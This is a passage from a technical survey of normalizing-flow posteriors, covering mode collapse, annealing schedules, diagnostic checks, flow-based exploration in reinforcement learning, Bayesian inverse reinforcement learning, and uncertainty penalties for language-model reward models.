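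For RealNVP, Soletskyi and colleagues searched for the critical separation in up to 128 dimensions, with 10 random seeds per setting. They counted a run as collapsed if less than 1% of its draws fell on one side of the midpoint, or if the average draws on the two sides pointed the same way. The critical separation fell as the dimension rose. When the flow started from noise that already had two peaks, in random positions, some seeds kept both modes at every separation tried, so restarting can help. They conclude that the optimisation causes collapse, rather than a lack of flexibility in the family. A bigger flow therefore may not prevent it.

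### Heating the posterior

The usual remedy is annealing. Training first targets a flattened posterior, proportional to p(θ | D)^β with β well below 1, in which the peaks merge, and then raises β to 1. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, worked out when this succeeds. With a two-Gaussian approximation, keeping β low for long enough lets the entropy term in the objective push the two components apart. Starting with a wide approximation is not enough. In 512 dimensions, the approximation collapsed even when its initial variance was large enough to cover both modes, and even when the variances were held at that value.

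For this case they derived an approximate probability of collapse. The two components start with a small random difference Z in how far they lean towards one mode. The hot phase multiplies that difference by a factor e^I, and both modes survive if the result is large enough:

P(collapse) = P(|Z| < 2εe^(−I)), with Z ~ N(0, 2/d) and ε = log(w/(1 − w)) / (2R²)

The dimension is d, and w is the heavier mode's share. After a hot start, the quantity I depends almost entirely on the annealing rate κ, the speed at which log β rises. With d = 512, R = 3 and w = 0.8, the formula gives 99% without annealing, about 25% at κ = 0.3 and 0.2% at κ = 0.1. A hotter start with the same number of steps requires a faster rate, so beyond some point raising the starting temperature does harm.

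They found the same pattern with RealNVP in 128 dimensions. The flow had eight coupling layers, the target's two modes held 80% and 20% of the probability, and each combination of starting temperature and annealing time had 200 runs. Collapse was inevitable without annealing or when the starting temperature was too low. A five-mode target behaved similarly. When the separation between modes is unknown, they advise lengthening the annealing whenever the starting temperature is raised.

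The success rates can include runs that get the weights of the modes wrong, though. Fogliani and colleagues count a run as collapsed if the variance of its draws along the line between the modes is below 1.6, and give about 2.6 as the value for a correct fit. But the correct variance is 6.76, and 2.6 is its square root, so the threshold may apply to the standard deviation instead. The smaller mode should get 20% of the draws, but a flow can pass with under 2% if the threshold applies to the variance, or under 5% if it applies to the standard deviation. An uncertainty penalty depends on these weights: with 2% of the draws at 0 and 98% at 4, the standard deviation in the two-hypothesis example is 0.75, still far below 2.06.

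The shape of the schedule also matters. The useful hot phase lasts roughly while β is below 1/R², which is 1/16 in that example. Only about 500 of the 10,000 updates in Rezende and Mohamed's linear schedule fall in this phase. With a geometric schedule between the same end points, the kind Fogliani and colleagues analysed, about 4,000 do.

Two other methods avoid fixing an annealing schedule in advance. Wang, Chi and Dinner (2025), in *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule*, start from the prior and bring in the likelihood gradually, moving on only when the flow's draws represent the current target well. On a model of a biochemical oscillator, this took a tenth of the computation of a widely used MCMC method. They train on the forward divergence, estimated by reweighting the flow's own draws, and note that even with this loss, training can miss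 regions where the flow has little probability. A region with no draws contributes nothing to the estimate.

In *FlowVAT*, Qin, Liang and Tunnell (2025) train a single flow at many temperatures at once, with the temperature as an input. They raise the temperature of the starting noise and the posterior together. If the posterior is Gaussian, the same map works at every temperature. Otherwise, the flow only has to relearn the non-Gaussian part. They tested the method on mixtures of five equally weighted Gaussians, using ten random mixtures for each number of dimensions. The true log p(D) was zero, so the ELBO equals minus the reverse KL.

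| Method | Modes found, 10 dimensions | ELBO | Modes found, 20 dimensions | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | 4.5 | −0.25 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Linear annealing | 4.7 | −0.68 | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| Adaptive annealing | 5.0 | −0.49 | 2.1 | −1.7 |
| FlowVAT | 5.0 | −0.45 | 3.4 | −1.2 |

In 20 dimensions, the plain flow kept only one of five modes. Its ELBO was −1.6, or −ln 5, which is what a perfect fit to that one mode would give. The 10-dimensional results are more worrying for anyone who selects models by ELBO, because the plain flow had the best ELBO of any method and still missed modes. Missing one mode in five lowers the ELBO by only 0.22, which is less than the ordinary fitting error of the methods that found all five. Qin and colleagues did not test modes of very unequal size.

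*Rényi-Regularized Flow-Based Variational Inference for Bayesian Calibration* changes the objective by adding a penalty for leaving regions of the prior uncovered. In a two-parameter problem with well-separated modes, two of eight runs with the penalty put less than 5% of their probability in one mode, compared with four of eight without it. Eight runs are too few to rule out chance, and the setting was one of 18 tried. Two measures of distance from the exact posterior also got worse, with reverse KL rising from 2.4 to 3.4 and total variation from 0.55 to 0.62. The paper concludes that the method is not a general solution. For a reward model, the penalty would also add uncertainty about features that the comparisons had already settled.

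### Bridges between the peaks

A flow that does keep both peaks must put almost no probability between them, so it has to stretch that region sharply. In the two-hypothesis example, the exact map from a standard Gaussian scales lengths by about 0.8 at each peak and about 1,500 at the midpoint. A trained flow usually stretches the midpoint less than that, which leaves a thin bridge of probability between the peaks, where the posterior has almost none.

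Baruah (2025), in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*, found such bridges in RealNVP flows on targets with two and three modes. These flows were trained on prior draws weighted by their likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the forward divergence, so the bridges are not limited to training with the ELBO. Starting from noise with three peaks largely removed the bridges on the three-mode targets. Noise with two peaks improved the KL divergence but left some of the probability further from where it belonged. The final training loss was nearly identical in every case, so it could not be used to tell which flows had bridges.

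A bridge is a much smaller problem for an uncertainty penalty than a lost peak is. Spreading 5% of the draws evenly between 0 and 4 lowers the standard deviation only from 2.06 to 2.03.

Baruah also tested flows on a physics problem with four parameters, where numerical integration showed that the exact posterior puts 81.1% of its probability in one mode and 18.9% in the other. Five flows with different architectures put an average of 82.4% in the first mode, with a spread of only 0.1 points. The error was more than ten times the spread because all five had learned from the same weighted sample and shared its bias. Agreement between repeated fits therefore shows that the training is stable, not that the fits are accurate. Checking predictions against the data couldn't expose the error either, because both modes imply the same value of the measured quantity, so any split between them, even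 50/50, would have matched the data equally well. Reward models have the same problem whenever two hypotheses agree on all the held-out comparisons and differ only on responses that nobody has compared.

### Tails the flow cannot grow

Some errors follow from the architecture, and no amount of training will remove them. A map T is Lipschitz if it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor L. Then |T(u)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|u|, and so

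P(|θ| > t) ≤ P(|u| > (t − |T(0)|) / L)

If u is Gaussian, the right side falls off like a Gaussian tail with a wider scale. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz flow cannot turn a light-tailed base distribution into a heavy-tailed one. The result covers RealNVP when its log-scale s is bounded and its shift t is Lipschitz. Without the bound on s, RealNVP could produce heavier tails, but they found that training became unstable.

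A two-dimensional Student-t target with two degrees of freedom illustrates the theorem. On the paper's measure of tail heaviness, the Gaussian base scored 0.15 and the target 0.81. RealNVP scored 0.15 whether it had two, three or five blocks of layers. A "tail-adaptive" flow, which replaces the Gaussian base with a Student-t base and learns its degrees of freedom along with the other parameters, scored 0.80.

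Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2022), in *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows*, showed that under mild extra conditions, a Lipschitz flow also cannot change the rate at which a power-law tail decays. If the base has the wrong decay rate, so does the output. And if all coordinates of the noise share the same degrees of freedom, the output has equally heavy tails in every direction, so their version gives each coordinate its own.

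This matters very little for reward models with a fixed Gaussian prior. The Bradley-Terry likelihood never exceeds 1, so the posterior density is at most p(θ)/p(D), and its tails are no heavier than the prior's. Ordinary Gaussian noise is therefore adequate. Under a Student-t prior, the tail stays heavy in directions that no comparison varied, but in directions with mixed results the likelihood falls off exponentially and makes the tail light. Liang and colleagues designed their flow for this mixture of tails. The planar and radial layers used to refine a Laplace approximation are especially limited, because each can move a draw only a bounded distance, so five of them leave the far tail of the Gaussian practically unchanged.

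### Capacity, batch size and gradient noise

Much of the disagreement about how well flows work comes from differences in how people train them. In 2024, Agrawal and Domke varied the main choices one at a time on synthetic posteriors that they could sample exactly. High-capacity flows did well when trained with large batches of draws and a low-variance gradient estimator, and Agrawal and Domke's recommended recipe matched or beat standard HMC packages.

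The flow's parameters φ affect log q(θ) by moving the draw θ and by changing the density at a fixed θ. The gradient from the second effect averages to zero, so the estimator can leave it out without introducing bias. The remaining gradient depends on the slope of log p − log q at each draw. When q equals the posterior, that slope is zero everywhere, so the gradient noise disappears and training can settle precisely.

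The noise also disappears at a collapsed solution. Near the peak at 4, log p − log q is constant at −ln 2, and its slope is zero at practically every draw. Low noise at the end of training is therefore not evidence that the flow has found every peak. Larger batches don't help much. Ten million draws from the collapsed approximation would include about 300 below the midpoint, but probably none within two standard deviations of the missed peak.

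### Importance weights

The cheapest check uses the flow's own draws. For each draw θ, compute

w(θ) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ)

If q is the exact posterior, every importance weight equals p(D). Uneven weights mean that q is wrong, and a few enormous ones mean that q puts too little probability somewhere important. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², expresses this unevenness as an equivalent number of equally weighted draws. Pareto k̂ is the shape parameter of a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to only the largest weights, and it is higher for heavier tails. Above 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite, and practitioners commonly distrust the approximation above about 0.7.

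The check is good at catching a q that is too narrow around a peak it has found. For a lost peak it is useless. In the two-hypothesis example, a q that keeps only the peak at 4 has weights of

w(θ) = ½ p(D) · (1 + exp(32 − 16θ))

Even at θ = 2.5, three standard deviations below the peak, the exponential is only 0.0003. So a sample of 2,000 draws will almost certainly have nearly identical weights, an effective sample size close to 2,000 and no heavy tail that k̂ could detect. All the weights are half what they should be, but we can't see that because we don't know p(D). A draw within one standard deviation of the lost peak would occur about once in 800 billion draws.

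In thousands of dimensions, the check can also flag an error that barely matters. If q is 2% too wide in each of 4,096 independent directions, the effective sample size is only 4.5% of the number of draws, but the standard deviation of any single reward is off by 2%. A high k̂ for a reward head therefore justifies further checks but isn't enough reason to discard the posterior.

Drawing some of the sample from a distribution other than the flow makes the check stronger. Baruah drew 10% of the points from the prior and the rest from the flow, and used the weights both to test the flow and to correct it. The corrected share of the larger mode was 81.0%, within its stated uncertainty of the exact 81.1%. This method depends on some prior draws landing in a missed region. Even with four parameters, only about two prior draws in 10,000 were effectively useful, and with 4,096 parameters there would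 be essentially none. Qin and colleagues instead drew from their flow at a higher temperature. In 20 dimensions, their estimate of p(D) was clearly biased at low temperatures and agreed with the true value at temperatures of 1.3 and above. An estimate that changes with the temperature is a warning sign that can be detected without knowing where the missing modes are.

### Simulation-based calibration

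One can also test the fitting procedure on problems with known answers. Simulation-based calibration works like this for a reward model:

1. Draw weights θ* from the prior.
2. Take the real pairs of responses and simulate raters' choices from the Bradley-Terry model with weights θ*.
3. Fit the flow to the simulated choices and take, say, 99 draws from it.
4. Record where the true reward gap between two chosen responses ranks among the 99 gaps that the draws give.
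5. Repeat a few hundred times.

If the fits are exact, all 100 ranks are equally likely. Ranks that pile up at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow, and a pile in the middle means they are too wide.

This check can catch a lost peak. If the simulated datasets lead to two equally likely peaks and the flow keeps only one, the true value lies in the lost peak half the time. In 200 repetitions, the true value would then fall outside the range of all 99 draws about 100 times, compared with about 4 times for exact fits. Running 200 fits is practical for a last layer, and would take under four hours on one graphics card at the speed Kristiadi and colleagues reported for their image classifiers.

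This check can also miss errors. A peak with 1% of the probability adds only about two such cases in 200, too few to notice. The check can detect a missing peak only if the chosen reward gap differs between the peaks. A procedure that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes perfectly, so one should also check that the posterior is narrower than the prior where there are data.

The simulated data may not resemble the real data either. With a prior standard deviation of 5 and pairs that differ by one unit, half of the simulated gaps exceed 3.4, so raters agree at least 97% of the time on those pairs. Real raters are much noisier. A flow could pass on these one-sided datasets and fail on the actual one, or the reverse. The simulated raters also follow the Bradley-Terry model by construction, so the test cannot detect that real raters deviate from it.

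### Long Monte Carlo runs

The most direct check is to sample the exact posterior by HMC and compare those draws with the flow's. This is fairly easy for a last-layer posterior. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior has only one peak, so the sampler can't miss another. For 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 stored features, each gradient takes about half a billion multiplications, which a graphics card does in milliseconds. The quantities to compare are the mean and spread of reward differences, including for responses that optimisation has produced.

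If the reference run takes little enough compute to use as a check, the developer could keep its samples and skip the flow, since scoring a response takes the same compute whichever method produced the samples. A flow on the last layer makes most sense when the developer has to refit the posterior often, such as after each new batch of comparisons, and can occasionally check it against a long run.

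HMC is no longer a reliable reference once the posterior covers adapters or hidden layers. Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, explains that Monte Carlo methods with local moves can stay trapped in one mode for extremely long times, because crossings become exponentially rarer as the barrier between modes rises. More data makes this worse; for example, duplicating every comparison doubles the part of the barrier that comes from the likelihood.

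A chain started from the trained network will then explore the same peak as a flow started from a Laplace approximation at that network. The two may agree closely while both miss the hypothesis under which the feature the policy relies on most is worthless. Chains and flows started from several separately trained networks are more likely to find it. If they settle in different places, either the posterior has more than one peak or the runs have not converged, and in both cases the spread from any single run is too small. It is mildly reassuring if they all settle in the same place, but training may lead to the same peak every time.

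## Approximate posteriors over rewards and value functions in reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far used posteriors only for prediction. A reinforcement-learning agent uses its posterior to choose actions, so errors in the posterior change what it does. The closest direct test of a flow posterior over a learned value model is *Randomized Value Functions via Multiplicative Normalizing Flows* (Touati, Satija and colleagues, 2018), which put multiplicative flows over the weights of a Q-network.

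### A flow over a Q-network

A Q-network is a value model with one output for each possible action. Training fits the prediction for action a in state s to a target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w⁻), with the maximum over actions a′

where r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached, and w⁻ is an older copy of the weights, called the target network.

Most agents explore by occasionally taking a random action. Thompson sampling is more selective. The agent draws one set of weights from the posterior and takes the action that looks best under those weights. An action with a very uncertain value will look best in some draws, so the agent tries it, and the new data make later draws agree. Touati and colleagues do this as follows:

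1. Draw a set of weights w from the flow posterior.
2. Take the action with the highest Q(s, a; w), and store what happened in a buffer of recent experience.
3. At regular intervals, pick a batch of stored transitions and compute their targets with the target network's noise set to zero.
4. Draw fresh weights and take a gradient step that lowers the average squared error plus λ times the KL cost.
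5. Draw fresh weights for the next actions. From time to time, copy the flow's parameters to the target network.

The weight λ sets the width of the posterior. If the targets scatter around the prediction with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, maximising the ELBO for N transitions requires λ = 2τ²/N. But the buffer discards old transitions, so its size N is not the amount of data the agent has learned from. Touati and colleagues therefore tuned λ, which means the width is in effect chosen for good play rather than inferred from the data. On Atari games they tried λ = α/N with α between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the correct α would be 2, and the values they tried would be equivalent to counting every transition between 200 and 2 million times. The posterior standard deviation of a well-measured network weight is proportional to √α, so it varies by a factor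 of 100 across this range.

The simplest test was a chain of n states in which the agent starts in the second state and can move left or right. The first state gives a reward of 0.001 and the last gives 1. An agent moving at random would go straight to the end of a 30-state chain about once in 270 million attempts, so an agent that relies on random exploration usually finds the small reward and stays there. Over ten runs per chain length, the flow agent solved the task consistently at every length, while the agent that took occasional random actions usually failed on chains of ten or more states. An agent with a mean-field Gaussian posterior also did well and was only slightly worse than the flow agent on very long chains.

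On Atari, the flow was applied only to the fully connected layers, and each agent played 40 million frames in each of five runs. The flow agent was ahead on Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, where the mean-field Gaussian failed completely. On four other games that demand exploration, its difference from the best alternative was within the margin of error, and no agent solved Montezuma's Revenge. Touati and colleagues also compared it with Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method in which one network has several output heads and the agent follows one head per episode. Out of 13 games, the flow agent was clearly ahead on 6, similar on 4 and behind on 3. If each agent were equally likely to win each of the 9 untied games, the flow agent would win at least 6 of them about a quarter of the time.

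The Gravitar result is the most informative about the variational family, because the mean-field agent uses the same algorithm with every multiplier z fixed at 1. But it covers only one game with five runs, and the gain may come from modelling dependencies between weights, as with any win over a mean-field Gaussian. Nobody measured how close either posterior was to the exact one.

Several later methods approximate the posterior in other ways. Those that *Priors Matter* reviews use a Laplace approximation or MCMC. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) continues this line of work by changing the prior.

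### Uncertainty that does not travel back

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argued that many popular ways of estimating uncertainty are "poorly-suited to sequential decision problems". Touati and colleagues report that this objection applies to their own method. It treats each Bellman error, the difference between a prediction and its target, as an independent draw from the posterior, so uncertainty does not propagate correctly from later states to earlier ones.

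Suppose an action in state A always leads to state B and gives no reward. The agent has taken it 1,000 times but has little data on what happens after B, so the value of B has a posterior standard deviation of 5 points. With γ = 0.99, the action's value is 0.99 times the value of B, so its standard deviation must be about 4.95 points. But the target network has no noise, so all 1,000 targets are the same number until its next update. A regression with a noise level of 1 then gives the action's value a standard deviation of about 0.03. Adding independent noise to each target would not help much, because the average of 1,000 draws with a standard deviation of 4.95 has a standard deviation of only 0.16.

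Bootstrapped DQN avoids this error because each head learns from its own targets. If the heads' estimates for B differ by 5 points, their estimates for the action that leads there will come to differ by 4.95. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) gives a general rule for propagating uncertainty over several time steps, much as the ordinary Bellman equation propagates value.

Touati and colleagues replied that their approach is still principled because fitting the Q-network is an ordinary regression while the target network stays fixed, and a Bayesian regression captures the uncertainty due to limited data. The variance should be large for actions the agent has rarely tried and fall as it tries them more. This is true of each regression, but it doesn't answer the objection, because each regression treats its targets as known. In the example, the agent has tried the action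 1,000 times but lacks data about B. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) later agreed with Osband. In *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, they list this method among several that fail to propagate epistemic uncertainty across time steps.

A more flexible flow would not fix the problem, because the exact posterior of the same regression is just as narrow. The problem may matter less than the example suggests, at least on Atari. Osband and colleagues proposed adding a fixed, random "prior" network to each member of an ensemble, so that members disagree even where there are no data. When Touati and colleagues added these networks to Bootstrapped DQN, its scores did not improve. A reward model fitted to human comparisons doesn't have this problem, because its labels come from people.

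### Why good exploration does not make a safe penalty

Even if a posterior clearly improved exploration, that would be little evidence that it is safe to use as an uncertainty penalty. An exploring agent seeks out uncertain actions and learns from the results, while a penalised agent avoids them. If the agent's data are fixed, no new observations can correct a posterior that is too narrow.

Suppose the agent knows that action A is worth 10. It estimates that B is worth 12, with a standard deviation of 1 when the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 6. In fact B is worth 5. Under Thompson sampling, the agent initially picks B about 98% of the time with the narrow posterior and 63% of the time with the correct one. Either way it soon tries B, sees the low rewards and lowers its estimate, so the final scores hardly differ. Now suppose the agent cannot collect data and ranks actions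 by the estimate minus one standard deviation. With the correct posterior, B scores 6 and the agent chooses A. With the narrow one, B scores 11, so the agent always chooses B and loses 5 points each time.

Language-model training is closer to the second case, because developers usually hold the reward model fixed while they optimise against it. Collecting new comparisons between rounds of training restores some of the correction. Tuning is also harder for language models. Touati and colleagues could tune the width of their posterior against the game score, which is the true reward. Developers who penalise a reward model have no equivalent that is easy to obtain, because an accurate, easily obtained measure of true quality would make the reward model unnecessary.

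Their chain and continuous-control results are even less informative about the posterior's width, because they switched off the noise before evaluating the agent. Those scores depend on what the agent learned while exploring, and a posterior with a badly wrong width could still have led it to the right data.

### Separate flows for noise and ignorance

Fellows and colleagues built an agent with two flows. The first models outcome noise by turning a Gaussian draw into one possible target for the chosen action. The second models epistemic uncertainty as a posterior over the first flow's parameters. The researchers knew of no earlier work that combined these two uses of flows.

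The wrong noise model gives the wrong posterior. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1,000 with some small, unknown probability and nothing otherwise, and 50 attempts have all given nothing. Under a Gaussian noise model with learned variance, these 50 identical outcomes make it almost certain that the average reward is zero. Under a model that allows for rare large rewards, with a uniform prior on their probability, the estimated average reward is about 19, with a standard deviation of about 19. Fellows and colleagues show that the distribution of the targets can be arbitrarily far from Gaussian even in simple problems.

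Their agent's value model also takes the whole history of the episode as input, not just the current state, so the value of an action can include what the agent would learn from it. They prove that Bootstrapped DQN with random priors can't represent this, because it can only mix policies that would each be best if the agent already knew the truth. In the tiger problem, a standard puzzle, one of two doors hides a tiger, and the agent can give up a small reward to listen before opening one. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so no mixture of such agents listens either.

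The main experiment extends this puzzle to a 7 × 7 grid with four victims to rescue and eight hazards. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors outperformed a standard recurrent agent but never learned to listen, whereas the two-flow agent did. After pre-training on related simulations, the two-flow agent rescued every victim in a new environment within a single episode and avoided the hazards, which a variant that saw only the current state kept hitting.

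That last comparison suggests that using the history accounts for much of the gain. Fellows and colleagues also varied the capacity of the noise flow and found that performance depended on it, since the flow must be rich enough to fit the outcomes but small enough to generalise. They did not report replacing the posterior flow with a Gaussian, so the experiment is better evidence for modelling noise and ignorance separately than for using a flexible posterior.

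### A posterior that works better when it is too narrow

Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan asked in *Priors Matter* whether the exact posterior is the right target in Q-learning. They raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, so that a temperature T below 1 makes the distribution narrower than the exact posterior. At T = 0, only the best-fitting network remains. If the prior and the likelihood are right, the exact posterior (T = 1) should perform best on average.

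They sampled the posterior with ten parallel MCMC chains, at five temperatures, on four small versions of Atari games with 50 runs each. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on the game for which they had tuned the settings at T = 1. Researchers had already found this "cold posterior effect" in image classifiers, but it is more surprising in reinforcement learning, where too little uncertainty should lead to too little exploration. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of networks, each trained to a single best fit, also beat the full posterior.

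MCMC has no variational family to restrict it, so van der Vaart and colleagues looked for the cause in the model. They found that the hidden-layer weights of networks trained on 18 environments had heavier tails than the usual Gaussian prior. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails (and is unrelated to the Laplace approximation), fitted much better. Using it as the prior improved the scores at T = 1 without retuning. A prior made from tiny flows, fitted to networks trained on other environments, improved them again and almost closed the gap to T = 0 in three of the four games.

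The Gaussian likelihood also fit poorly. Statistical tests on 19 environments rejected both a Gaussian and a logistic distribution for the prediction errors in every one. The error distributions also differed so much between environments that no single replacement seemed likely to fit them all. Van der Vaart and colleagues then gave the agent a likelihood fitted to the errors of an already trained agent in the same game. In three games the full posterior now beat the single best fit, as it should in theory. But in the fourth the agent learned nothing, and all the agents with learned likelihoods did considerably worse than those with only a learned prior. The suspected reason is that the likelihood also serves as the training loss, and a sharply peaked loss gives very large gradients early in training, when the errors are still widely spread.

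With the usual prior, a flow that came closer to the exact posterior would presumably have made these agents play worse. A developer who chose the temperature by game score would end up with an overconfident posterior, and a penalty based on that posterior would then be too small.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, where the answer can be checked

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of what an expert did. It is closer to reward modelling than Q-learning is, because the reward itself is unknown and the evidence is a person's choices. The usual likelihood says that the expert picks action a in state s with probability

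P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)), summed over actions a′

where Q* is the value of each action under the unknown reward if the expert acts optimally from then on, and β is how reliably the expert picks the best one. With only two actions this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with βQ* in place of the score.

The obstacle is computational. To test one candidate reward, we must solve the whole planning problem to get Q*, and a sampler has to test thousands of candidates. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a method called ValueWalk, which samples Q* directly and then works out the reward it implies:

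R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

ValueWalk samples Q-values and computes the rewards from them, which takes one step instead of a full planning run. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), so its samples can serve as the reference posterior. On a small gridworld, they matched those of an older and much slower sampler.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues used the samples to check AVRIL, a variational method that Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test environment was a 3 × 3 grid with a goal worth 10, a dangerous square worth −30, and 50 steps of demonstrations. AVRIL had three faults:

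- Its posterior was much too narrow in some states, so narrow that the true rewards of the goal and of the dangerous square were extremely unlikely under it.
- It did not lower the reward of the dangerous square, because the expert never went there and AVRIL does not use knowledge of how actions lead to new states. A version that does use this knowledge fixed the fault.
- It missed the shape of the posterior. The exact posterior for the dangerous square had a strong skew, and AVRIL fits a Gaussian.

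A flow could correct only the last of these. In the exact samples, the goal's reward could also be mildly negative, but only if the other squares' rewards were negative too, since the expert might be heading to the goal to escape them. AVRIL cannot represent this dependence because it treats the rewards of different states as independent, but a Gaussian with a full covariance could capture at least part of it.

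### What a flow would not repair in AVRIL

The narrowness comes from the way AVRIL avoids planning. It fits a Gaussian q for the reward together with a single Q-function, a point estimate with no uncertainty of its own. For each demonstrated step, the objective is

log P(a | s) − KL(q || prior) + η log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

The last term increases with the density that q assigns to the one reward implied by the Q-function. At a step where that reward equals the prior mean and the prior has variance v₀, the objective is highest when q has variance (1 − η)v₀, for η below 1. If η is 1 or more, shrinking the variance always raises the objective, so q collapses to a point. Neither result depends on the number of demonstrations, so the reported uncertainty reflects the choice of η rather than the evidence.

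Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed this sensitivity on another 3 × 3 grid. At η = 0.1, the AVRIL posterior was practically the prior. At 0.2, the standard deviation had fallen below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the exact posterior had values between 40 and 64. At 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight of them. (Collapse can start well below η = 1 if the last term counts several times for each KL term.)

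Chan and van der Schaar note that more expressive distributions could replace the Gaussian. But a very flexible flow would satisfy the last term even more easily, with a thin spike at the implied reward that contains almost none of the probability. The rest of the distribution could then stay at the prior, so the flow would nearly maximise the objective while remaining far from the posterior.

The 2026 paper's own method, QVIRL, replaces the point estimate with a Gaussian over the optimal Q-values, including the correlations between them, and derives the reward posterior from that Gaussian. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with 5,000 ValueWalk samples on each of 100 random 8 × 8 grids, using five short demonstrations per grid. They set AVRIL's η to the value that worked best on ten other grids.

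| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward samples | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

QVIRL also uses a Gaussian, but changing what the Gaussian describes removed about 70% of AVRIL's distance from the exact reward posterior and brought the intervals to almost exactly the right coverage. Most of AVRIL's error therefore cannot be due to the Gaussian family. A flow could remove at most the remaining 30% here, and part of that probably comes from QVIRL's approximations of the likelihood and of the maximum over actions. The action predictions improved much less than the reward posterior did, so good coverage doesn't make a posterior accurate in every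 respect.

The coverage figures also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the true rewards came from the prior distribution and the simulated expert followed the assumed likelihood. The test therefore measures only approximation error, much like simulation-based calibration.

The same grids allow a rare comparison of cautious policies under an exact and an approximate posterior. For each method, one policy maximised the average return over the whole posterior, and a cautious one maximised it over the worst 10% of cases. A random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100 under the true reward. The last column evaluates every policy under the exact posterior.

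| Policy | True return | Return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |

A cautious policy lost no true return with the exact posterior. With QVIRL's Gaussian, it lost about 4 points and gained less than 1 in the worst cases, although differences this small are close to the noise. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. If so, a flow could help a cautious policy even where it barely improves average predictions, and a perfect approximation would add roughly the 9 points that separate the two cautious policies. Some of the exact reward posteriors on their small grid were noticeably negatively skewed. Bajgar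 and colleagues mention that a simple invertible transformation of the Gaussian, in effect a very small flow, could add skew.

Caution helped AVRIL the most, taking it from worse than random to clearly better, so a penalty can help even when the posterior behind it is poor. Caution can also penalise good policies, and no approximation can remove this drawback. The best policy had a true return of 100 but scored −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases under the exact posterior, because it crossed squares that the demonstrations gave little information about.

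## Uncertainty penalties on reward models: what has been measured

Nearly all published tests of uncertainty penalties on language reward models use Gaussian posteriors or small ensembles. Only some of these tests optimise responses against the penalised score, which is the step where over-optimisation appears.

### Three penalties and three responses

Suppose m draws from a posterior, or the m members of an ensemble, give a response the rewards r₁, …, r_m, with average r̄ and standard deviation s. Three cautious scores are common:

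standard-deviation penalty: r̄ − k·s

variance penalty: r̄ − k·s²

worst case: min(r₁, …, r_m)

The number k sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows all three, with k = 1, for invented responses scored by five reward models.

| Response | Five rewards | Average | Standard-deviation penalty | Variance penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2 |
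| B | 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6.0 | 1.8 | −12.0 | 0 |

C scores highest under the plain average, B under the standard-deviation penalty, and A under the other two. Whether B or A is the better choice depends on whether the low reward that one model gives B reflects a real flaw.

The choice also depends on k. Under the standard-deviation penalty, C is chosen when k is below 0.45, B when k is between 0.45 and about 1.4, and A above that. Under the variance penalty, the switches come at 0.07 and 0.57. The two penalties are therefore not equally strong at the same k. If s is 0.1 and k is 10, the standard-deviation penalty deducts 1 point and the variance penalty deducts 0.1.

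The worst-case score has no k, but the number of draws sets the strength of the penalty in the same way. If the rewards are Gaussian, the lowest of 5 draws is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below it. A developer who replaced an ensemble of five with 100 draws from a flow would therefore get a much lower score even if the posterior were the same.

The choice of penalty also limits what a flow can contribute. The first two penalties depend only on the mean and variance, so two posteriors with the same mean and variance for every response produce the same ranking, even if their shapes differ. A flow can still help by getting the mean or variance right, but a Gaussian can be fitted to match them. Skew and tails directly affect only a worst-case score or a bound such as the 5% quantile.

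### Laplace penalties under best-of-n

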